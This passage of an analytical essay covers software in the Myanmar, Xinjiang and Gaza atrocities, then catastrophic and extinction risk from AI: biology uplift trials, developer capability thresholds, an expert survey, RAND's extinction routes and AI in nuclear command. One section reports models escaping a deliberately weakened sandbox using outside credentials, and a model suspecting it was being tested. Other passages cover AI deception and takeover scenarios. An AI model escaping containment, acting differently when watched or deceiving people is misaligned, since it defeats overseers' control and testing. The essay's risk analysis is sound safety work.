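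The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful. Nobody outside the army has been able to test either account. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2024 Human Rights Watch finding that four digital tools the army was using relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Radeljić also acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to trace a particular death to a particular calculation.

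In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts of genocide in Gaza with the intent to destroy the Palestinians there. It inferred the intent from statements by Israeli leaders and from the pattern of conduct, which included the siege and the destruction of hospitals. Israel called the report distorted and false. The commission's finding does not depend on the targeting software, since a siege can be carried out without it.

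The commission is not a court, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Israel rejected the allegations in a March 2026 filing and said that its campaign targeted Hamas and other terrorist groups, according to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that South Africa's reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's answer on 22 May 2029.

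The Myanmar judgment will affect the Gaza case without settling it. A military aim is no longer a sufficient defence, but South Africa still has to exclude every reasonable explanation for Israel's conduct other than genocidal intent. Israel points to telephone warnings, leaflets and evacuation corridors as evidence that it tried to spare civilians. According to *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Kersten, who believes that Israel has committed genocide, expects closer scrutiny of food, water and medical care. In the Myanmar case, the judges found insufficient proof that the conditions imposed on the Rohingya could have killed a substantial part of them over time.

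### Four mechanisms

People who describe these cases as "AI-assisted genocide" run together four things that software might do. The cases support them unevenly.

| Mechanism | Myanmar | Xinjiang | Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying members of a group | None shown | Some evidence, and better evidence from elsewhere in China | Weak; the reported aim was to find militants |
| Spreading incitement | Good evidence that it spread, little on how much violence it caused | None shown | None shown for these systems |
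| Speeding up the selection of targets | None shown | Good evidence, for detention | Good evidence on speed; Israel disputes how the systems worked |
| Diffusing responsibility | Some, between Meta and the army | Some, when police gave the platform as the reason for detention | Officers' accounts, which Israel disputes |

The persecutors seldom had difficulty identifying members of the group they targeted. Soldiers in Rakhine knew which villages were Rohingya. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so the Xinjiang platform mainly sorted people within a population the police could already identify. The clearest example of software used to pick out members of an ethnic group comes from outside Xinjiang. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used facial recognition 500,000 times in one month to check whether passers-by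 were Uyghurs.

Lavender could even count as the reverse of this mechanism, because a system that distinguishes militants from other Palestinians is supposed to narrow an attack. Whether it did so depends on the score at which the army treated a man as a target, and the officers said commanders lowered that score when they wanted more targets. An army can therefore use such a system to attack more people.

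The haste of a 20-second review matters much more in Gaza than it would at a police desk in Xinjiang, because a mistaken bombing in Gaza kills a family. A man wrongly detained in Xinjiang may be released, though he may have lost years of his life.

Responsibility is the hardest of the four to document because it concerns what people feel and later claim. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, in western Xinjiang. The list often gives the platform's flag as the ground for detention, as if that were reason enough. One of Abraham's sources in Gaza said that "the machine did it coldly", and that this had made it easier. Both examples suggest that software can make people feel less responsible. They are weaker evidence that it prevents others from holding those people responsible, since each system had an owner and people chose its settings.

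Software can also make responsibility easier to establish, because it can leave investigators much more evidence than a rumour spread by word of mouth. In 2022 the head of the UN's investigative body for Myanmar said Facebook had handed over millions of items from networks of accounts it had removed for hiding who ran them, according to MGR Online's *ผู้สอบสวน UN เผยเฟซบุ๊กมอบข้อมูลอาชญากรรมสงครามในพม่าให้หลายล้านรายการ*.

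### Can genocide happen without anyone intending it?

Radeljić calls what happened in Gaza "genocide by algorithm", by which he means extermination in which opaque computer systems automate and justify mass violence. He asks readers to see genocide as "potentially emergent from engineered systems", and not only as the product of an actor's intention. He thinks this challenges the legal requirement of intent.

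Some of his examples are poor. He lists Iron Dome among the systems that automate the choice of targets in Gaza, but Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets. The larger problem is that his claim could describe at least three situations that the law treats differently.

He often describes a government that uses software to hide its intent, killing civilians on purpose and then blaming a program error. In such a case, the government intended the violence, so it did not emerge from the system. The Myanmar judgment also makes this excuse less useful. Where Myanmar had withheld relevant information or blocked investigators, the Court drew inferences from the facts more freely, although it did not lower the standard of proof. Judges might do the same when a government refuses to disclose how its targeting software works.

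He still has a point, because genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, and prosecutors would also have to rule out the explanation that the program made mistakes. They would need to show, for instance, that commanders had learned of the errors and kept the same settings, which may be impossible without the army's records.

Many people may also want to destroy a group without anyone directing them. For example, a ranking system might spread a rumour until thousands of people in a hundred towns attack their neighbours. Each attacker who means to destroy the group can be guilty of genocide, because the law does not require a central plan. A state that could have stopped the attackers may also have failed in its duty to prevent genocide, as the Court found Myanmar had with civilians who acted alongside its forces. Genocidal violence could therefore emerge from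 a system built by a company that wanted only to sell advertisements, although a great many of the attackers would intend to destroy the group.

The third situation is the hardest for the law to deal with. Suppose an army trains a system to recognise insurgents in a province where all the known insurgents speak the same minority language. The system learns to treat telephone calls in that language as a sign of insurgency. Officers approve its target lists in seconds, and clerks record everyone killed as an insurgent. The army then trains the next version on those records, so it rates speakers of the language as more likely to be insurgents. After two years most of the minority's men are dead, although every officer believed he was fighting a rebellion.

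In law this is not genocide, because nobody had the specific intent to destroy the group, though it could involve other grave crimes, including attacks on civilians. On the outcome reading of genocidal risk, the army ran this risk from the day it switched the system on. Claudia Card would probably also call the campaign genocidal if the officers could reasonably have foreseen the result and were to blame for not checking.

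The gap in the law matters most before any killing, because a state's duty to prevent genocide depends on a serious risk of genocide as the law defines it. If nobody intends to destroy a group, that duty may never begin, however many people an AI system could kill. This is a stronger reason to assess AI systems by outcome, without requiring intent, than to change the legal definition of genocide. An engineer testing a targeting system needs to know whom it is likely to kill, and can assess that without the proof of intent a court needs to convict someone of genocide.

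None of the three cases fits the third situation. In Myanmar, the Court found that the army intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya. In Xinjiang, officials planned the detentions and ordered police to act on the platform's lists. In Gaza, whatever the truth about Lavender, commanders decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable when attacking targets. Facebook's ranking comes closest to Radeljić's idea, since it could amplify hatred that nobody at the company wished to spread, but the army was the source of that hatred and provided the soldiers.

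### What the cases suggest about future risk

The evidence therefore concerns people who used AI to persecute or attack others. It does not show whether an AI system might destroy a group on its own initiative, and it is at best indirect evidence about the risk to groups that nobody currently wants to harm.

Mass killing does not require AI systems. In Rwanda in 1994, killers using machetes, guns, radio broadcasts and identity cards murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Software also does not always save labour. The Xinjiang platform produced so many alerts that the police needed officers to follow them up, and the region recruited tens of thousands of officers.

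Where software does replace people, though, it removes some who might have refused, delayed or talked to a journalist. Abraham could report on Lavender because six officers described their work. If a later system needs a tenth as many officers to produce the same number of targets, an army will have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might object. But one engineer with access to a large system's logs may know more than a hundred officers who each saw a few files.

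Software might make the largest difference in the persecution of groups that are scattered and hard to recognise. The religious minority in the earlier example has 30,000 members, who live as single families in 6,000 towns. If each town has 5,000 inhabitants, a persecutor without a register would have great trouble finding them among 30 million people. A system that inferred religion from phone records, recognised 99% of the members and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 29,700 members and 299,700 other people. Only about one flagged person in eleven would belong to the group, but the search would shrink from 30 million people to about 330,000, which an ordinary police force could check door to door.

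## AI as a catastrophic and an existential risk

In Myanmar, Xinjiang and Gaza, governments already had the soldiers, police or aircraft they needed, and the software at most helped them. People who fear catastrophe or extinction from AI mostly worry instead that it might let a small group kill on a scale that only states have managed so far, or that AI systems might escape human control altogether.

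By the end of 2026, there was some direct evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, most of it from tests of what AI models can do. The case that AI could cause human extinction still rested on argument.

### A trial with novices

The most careful public test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

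Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

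The AI users did better on some lesser measures. In growing human cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further in each task. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

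The trial was also easier in some ways than making a real weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone who passed all five tasks would still have had much more to do to produce a weapon, and more again to cause mass deaths with it.

However, the models are well over a year old, and many participants used them poorly. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to show the model their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The biggest gap is that the trial left out trained scientists. A modest uplift could matter far more to someone already close to succeeding than to someone who will almost certainly fail anyway.

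### Anthropic's tests with experts

Anthropic tests its models with experts. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. CB-2 matters more for mass harm because the company's benchmark for new weapons is a disaster comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Opus 5 at the same level in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, reports the same judgment for Mythos 5.1.

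The newest model is Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which specialists used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing a typical submission without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging which ideas were new.

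Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. thezvi agrees, but complains that the company has not said what result would have changed its mind. This is a serious weakness because, if each model is slightly better than the last and nobody has fixed the threshold in advance, the company can always conclude that the latest improvement was too small to matter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, although it admitted doubt in June, which suggests that it does not simply give the convenient answer.

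These findings concern what the model can do before safeguards are applied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same model. The public gets Fable, which has filters against misuse, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new Fable blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic considers the filters as robust as before. If so, they now interrupt fewer innocent users, but outsiders cannot tell that from the number of blocks alone.

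Some of the people the filters are meant to stop may be scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish whether any of them wanted a weapon, but the case suggests that a trial with novices misses part of the danger.

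The filters also stop working if someone steals the model, because a thief could run it without them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

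### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model to reach that level. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

An attacker with that ability could do enormous financial damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. That is ten times the threshold for catastrophic damage in California's law, yet no cyberattack is known to have killed people in large numbers. To overturn a community, attackers would probably have to cut off power or clean water until people died or left, while repair crews worked to restore service. OpenAI's rating makes such an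 attack easier to imagine, but it measures only the ability to break in.

Defenders can use the same ability. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that each round of work with Anthropic's models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But a browser updates itself within days, while a water company may run the same control equipment for twenty years. The most dangerous period may therefore be when attackers have strong models and old equipment is still in use.

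### What 272 experts expected

None of these tests gives a probability of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the best-known attempt to estimate one, a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

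For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The points on the top level, "catastrophic", are that expert's probability of catastrophe. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions specific to AI, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
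|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with precautions, none fell below 5%.

These numbers cover more than mass death. Besides a million deaths, the top level includes the collapse of democracy and losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. An expert who gave 20% to weapons and cyberattacks may have been thinking mostly of expensive computer failures, and the published averages do not separate these from mass death. Under the community-based definition, a purely financial loss would not count.

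The risks also cannot be added together. Suppose 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The organisers did not ask how the risks were related, but they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap by definition. An AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

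The experts may also be too pessimistic. The survey's organisers point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Because that threshold is so high, these estimates hardly conflict with the experts' figures.

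MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, notes that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for a loss of $100 billion, which is under 0.1% of what the world economy produces in a year. The survey is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating how likely mass death is.

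### RAND's three routes to extinction

A million deaths would be about one person in 8,300, far short of extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND studied three possible means by which AI could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

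The first means was nuclear war. They thought some people would probably survive it, even if an AI system started it and a nuclear winter followed.

The second was disease. They could not rule out extinction, but it would be hard to cause. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 830,000 people alive, many of them on islands or in remote settlements that had closed their borders. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to find these people and kill them by other means.

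The third was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. If an AI system had enough of them manufactured and released, the whole Earth could become too hot for people to survive. Even people on remote islands would not escape the heat, so this is the most plausible of the three ways to kill the last survivors. But it would require a huge industrial effort that people would have to overlook, or fail to stop, for years.

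In all three cases, Vermeer and his colleagues found that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that do the killing, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice in time;
- the ability to keep running when no people are left to maintain it.

They could not show that AI would meet these conditions, or that it never could. The last condition seems the furthest from being met in 2026. Computers depend on power stations, chip factories and mines, which all depend on people, so a system that killed everyone now would soon stop working.

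The four conditions are not independent. An AI system capable of running mines and factories without people would probably also be good at deception, and people would probably have given it control of many machines already. Giving each condition a small probability and multiplying the four would therefore make extinction look much less likely than it is.

### Whose intent?

The first of RAND's conditions, an objective of extinction, looks necessary only because of the routes RAND chose to study. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does not assume it. The paper defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It illustrates each case with a story.

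| Who intends to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and cover farmland with solar panels. People starve. |
| States | Armies program drone fleets to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a line. One response triggers another until the war is global. |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease after preparing a vaccine for its own staff. |
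| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack in computer simulations. |
| AI systems | AI systems take power, build an economy that no longer needs people, and use living things as raw material. |

These five cases cover every possible omnicide, because either nobody intended to kill or somebody did. A scenario that fits more than one goes into the first that applies. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, since it would not involve killing.

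"Intent" has a much weaker meaning here than in the law of genocide. It requires only that someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody wanted to kill everyone. In the drone war, each government wants to defeat its enemy and none wants to end humanity, but the war still counts as intentional omnicide by states. Under the legal standard of intent for genocide, the omnicide would count as accidental.

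The first story is the most useful addition to RAND's analysis. Nobody in it sets out to harm people, and no machine needs to hide anything. Farming becomes less profitable than other uses of land, and people no longer have the votes or the money to protect it. The story is close to what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. It still requires machines that can run an economy without people, so it removes at most three of RAND's conditions. Its weak point is that billions of people would have to let the robots outvote them while they could still refuse.

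The stories are uneven as evidence for extinction. Most people die in the one about the robotics company and almost everyone dies in the one about drones, but only the last story clearly ends with no survivors. The stories also have no probabilities attached, and some of their dates already look wrong. Humanoid robots are supposed to become commonplace from 2027, but by the end of 2026 few people had ever encountered one. Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities to avoid, in answer to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, so the dates matter little for that purpose.

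### AI in nuclear command

The story about automated retaliation has a real counterpart in nuclear command. AI could make nuclear war more likely when sensors warn of an attack, when advisers describe the options, and when someone gives and transmits the order.

Warning systems already make mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered it.

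AI might reduce such errors by comparing many more signals than an officer can. But real attacks are so rare that even with a very good system, most alarms would be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of real attacks. If it also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms to one in 10,000 days, an alarm would still have only about a 1% chance of being real.

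The danger then lies in how people react. With the old system, officers see a false alarm every three years or so and learn to doubt it. With the new one they see one every 27 years, so many would never see one in their careers, and might believe the first. A simple formula shows what matters:

yearly risk of a mistaken war = false alarms per year × chance that leaders launch after one

AI makes the first number smaller, but if it makes the second more than ten times larger, the risk in this example goes up. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and it probably depends on how armies train their officers.

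At the second point, a leader may have only minutes to decide, and an AI system might summarise the intelligence and recommend a response. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries in a simulated crisis. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models chose to use nuclear weapons. A simulation is weak evidence about what a general would do with a model's advice, and those models are now old. The results are still a reason to test such systems thoroughly before any army relies on them.

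Launch could become fully automatic at the third point, the order itself. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. Its designers later said that if leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers were a last human check, and an AI system in their place would have no reason of its own to hesitate.

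AI can also increase the risk of nuclear war without being used in the command system. If it helped one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack. It might then plan to launch sooner and on less evidence. A cyberattack on a warning system could have a similar effect, since the victim might take it for the start of a war.

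In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. Russia has made no equally clear public promise. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

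The promises deal mainly with the third point, although the American one also covers actions critical to informing the president. Nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps such a promise. A person can also have the final say without much real control. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said they often spent 20 seconds on a name. A president with six minutes to decide and a summary written by a machine may have similarly little control.

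None of this makes extinction much more likely if RAND's analysis is right, but a greater chance of nuclear war raises the catastrophic risk and, on the outcome reading, the genocidal risk.

### The sceptics' case

Many researchers think extinction from AI is too speculative to guide policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the fullest cases for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society, but over decades.

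Their main reason is that an invention has little effect until people use it. Hospitals, armies and power companies adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can kill, and regulators often require them to. A model may pass a medical examination years before any hospital lets it treat patients unsupervised.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very clever system can do little harm if it has no access to money, machines or weapons, and people decide what access it gets. Engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it, and build in cutoff switches, even if they do not fully understand its goals. On this view, Bostrom's paperclip machine is implausible, because nobody would give so much control to a system that had failed to show common sense in smaller jobs.

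The biology trial supports part of this case. The models did very well on written biology tests but hardly helped novices finish the laboratory work. Sceptics can also point to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which experienced forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI specialists put it at 3%. But both groups thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

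Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any such probability estimate means much, because there is no record of similar events to calculate it from and no agreed theory to derive it from. This is a fair objection to precise estimates, but it applies equally to any confident claim that the probability is negligible.

The best reply to the sceptics is to question their assumption that people will hand over power slowly and only after good tests. Companies compete to release models first, and AI may shorten the time between releases. According to thezvi, the testing organisation METR estimated that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps up to three. Faster research does not make hospitals adopt AI sooner, but the systems they eventually adopt could be far more capable than those regulators had in mind.

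A second reply is that good tests are becoming harder to run. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
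|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is encouraging for sceptics, because engineers reduced a dangerous behaviour by more than 90% in about five months, and people make normal technologies safe in the same way. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to observe the model where it has no reason to suspect a test, and where an escape could do real harm.

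## The argument that such risks may not be run

Some people would refuse to let a developer test an AI model where an escape could do real harm, whatever we might learn, if the harm could be large enough. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some losses are so great that no benefit to other people justifies risking them.
2. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can threaten such losses.
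3. Some AI systems could threaten them too.
4. Therefore nobody may build or use those systems.

Because of the words "to other people", the argument does not rule out risking only one's own life, as a patient does when she agrees to a dangerous operation. Opponents can reject any of the three premises, or accept them all and still deny that a ban follows, for instance because someone else would build the systems anyway.

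### Is any benefit large enough?

Suppose an AI system would let doctors prevent a million deaths a year for a century, but building it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected benefit is 100 million lives, and the expected loss is 1% of 8.3 billion, or 83 million. Someone who compares only these numbers should build the system unless the chance of extinction is above about 1.2%.

Most people would probably refuse this gamble. They can still reason from expected values, because the calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later. If extinction also prevented 100 billion future lives, roughly the number of people born so far, the highest chance worth taking would fall to about one in 1,100. But counting future lives this way treats the absence of unborn people as a loss, which Parfit's critics deny. It can also support running the risk, since an AI system that helped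 to stop pandemics might save more future lives than it endangered.

Defenders of an absolute limit think the comparison itself is wrong. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones, although more people would live. In the same way, they say, nobody may risk everyone's life to help the sick. But the surgeon is certain to kill, while the builder of the AI system would probably harm nobody, and we let people impose small risks of death on strangers, as every driver does.

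So the defenders need a reason to treat extinction differently from a road death. A fairly good one is that extinction leaves nobody to benefit from the risky activity, receive compensation or learn from the mistake. Pedestrians put at risk by traffic also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and after a fatal crash, courts can compensate the victim's family and engineers can learn from what happened. This reason is weaker for the loss of a town, whose survivors can at least receive new homes.

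Another reason not to run such risks is that the people exposed to them have not consented. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, observes that a dam puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits. Residents below a dam can at least vote, protest or move. Nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk of extinction from AI, and people could not escape that risk by moving.

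However, a rule that required everyone's consent would give each of 8.3 billion people a veto, even over a vaccine. The sick people in the example did not consent to go without treatment either. The Health and Safety Executive thinks societies should decide about major risks through public discussion and representative institutions. That works for a British power station, but no elected institution represents humanity. As a practical substitute, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who make such decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and should at least include people with no money or power at stake. The lack of consent is therefore a good objection to a few companies deciding for everyone, but it does not show that such risks may never be run.

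### No probability is zero

An absolute rule against risking extinction also has to cope with the fact that almost anything might conceivably contribute to it. The philosopher Don Howard calls the underlying mistake the "apocalyptic fallacy". If the loss is infinitely bad, then for any probability above zero:

probability × infinite loss = infinite loss

If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts as much as a one-in-two chance. Refusing to build an AI system does not avoid the problem, because the refusal might also lead to extinction, for example by leaving us without a medicine in the next pandemic. Every option is then infinitely bad, so we cannot rank them by expected harm. Howard concludes in *AI vs The Bomb* that warnings of doom prevent careful thought about AI.

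This is a good objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss, but not to every strict rule. Defenders of a strict rule can treat extinction as an enormous finite loss, or say that the rule applies only above some probability. If they choose a probability limit, they have to accept that risks below it can be weighed against benefits. The limit also has to cover the total risk from all projects over a stated time. If it applied to each project separately, a company could get under it by dividing a project with a one-in-10,000 risk into ten with a one-in-100,000 risk each.

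### The calculation about igniting the air

Physicists faced a version of this problem in 1942. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, says he worked on the problem at once and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

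Whether such a reaction spreads depends on a ratio:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses per second ÷ energy the reactions release per second

If the ratio is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions heat it, and the reactions die out. Electrons in the hot air cause most of the heat loss by giving off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. In a secret report of 1946, physicists at Los Alamos deliberately exaggerated the danger at each doubtful step. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than anyone expected. Even then, the lowest ratio they found was about 1.6.

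To reach the temperature at which the factor was that low, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. The physicists estimated that this would take the complete fission of over 1,000 tonnes of material. The bomb in the first atomic test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The physicists still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

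In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had described the decision to her as a matter of probability. She quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Yet by her account, he also said the project had gone ahead because the calculated risk was slightly below a limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and there had been no chance at all.

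If Buck was right, Compton combined an absolute rule with a threshold. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing several times that many people on an average day. So someone who counted only people then alive, and not future generations, could have approved the test if they expected it to shorten the war by a day.

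Bethe was right about the physics, but even physicists make mistakes. Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an estimate of a tiny risk should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a one-in-100 chance of disaster if it does, the total risk is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible error. The designers of the Bravo test made a serious error when they expected one form of lithium in the bomb to contribute almost nothing, and so underestimated the yield. The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere had much wider margins, since no planned bomb came near the necessary size.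 But the mistake at Bravo is a good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate without such margins.

Saunders says he could have accepted the Trinity test because the evidence was overwhelming, but would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. He thinks a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. He doubts that anyone can calculate the danger from AI as precisely, because nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems behave. Of the evidence that developers might offer instead, he ranks a safety argument that is backed by tests and broadly accepted by scientists near the top. He ranks a patch for a dangerous behaviour whose cause the developer doesn't understand near the bottom, because the system may have many similar faults.

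### Britain's limits for nuclear plants

The Health and Safety Executive published its limits after a public inquiry into a new reactor, Sizewell B, asked it how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. It revised them in 1992. In its terms, people tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it lower if possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it much as it is. Inspectors do not allow a risk above the upper limit. Between that limit and the level at which people accept the risk, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost.

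These limits apply to one person's chance of dying in a year. The last two columns of the table show what the same numbers would mean if they were the chance of human extinction.

| Chance per year | What the British limit covers | Chance of extinction over a century | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
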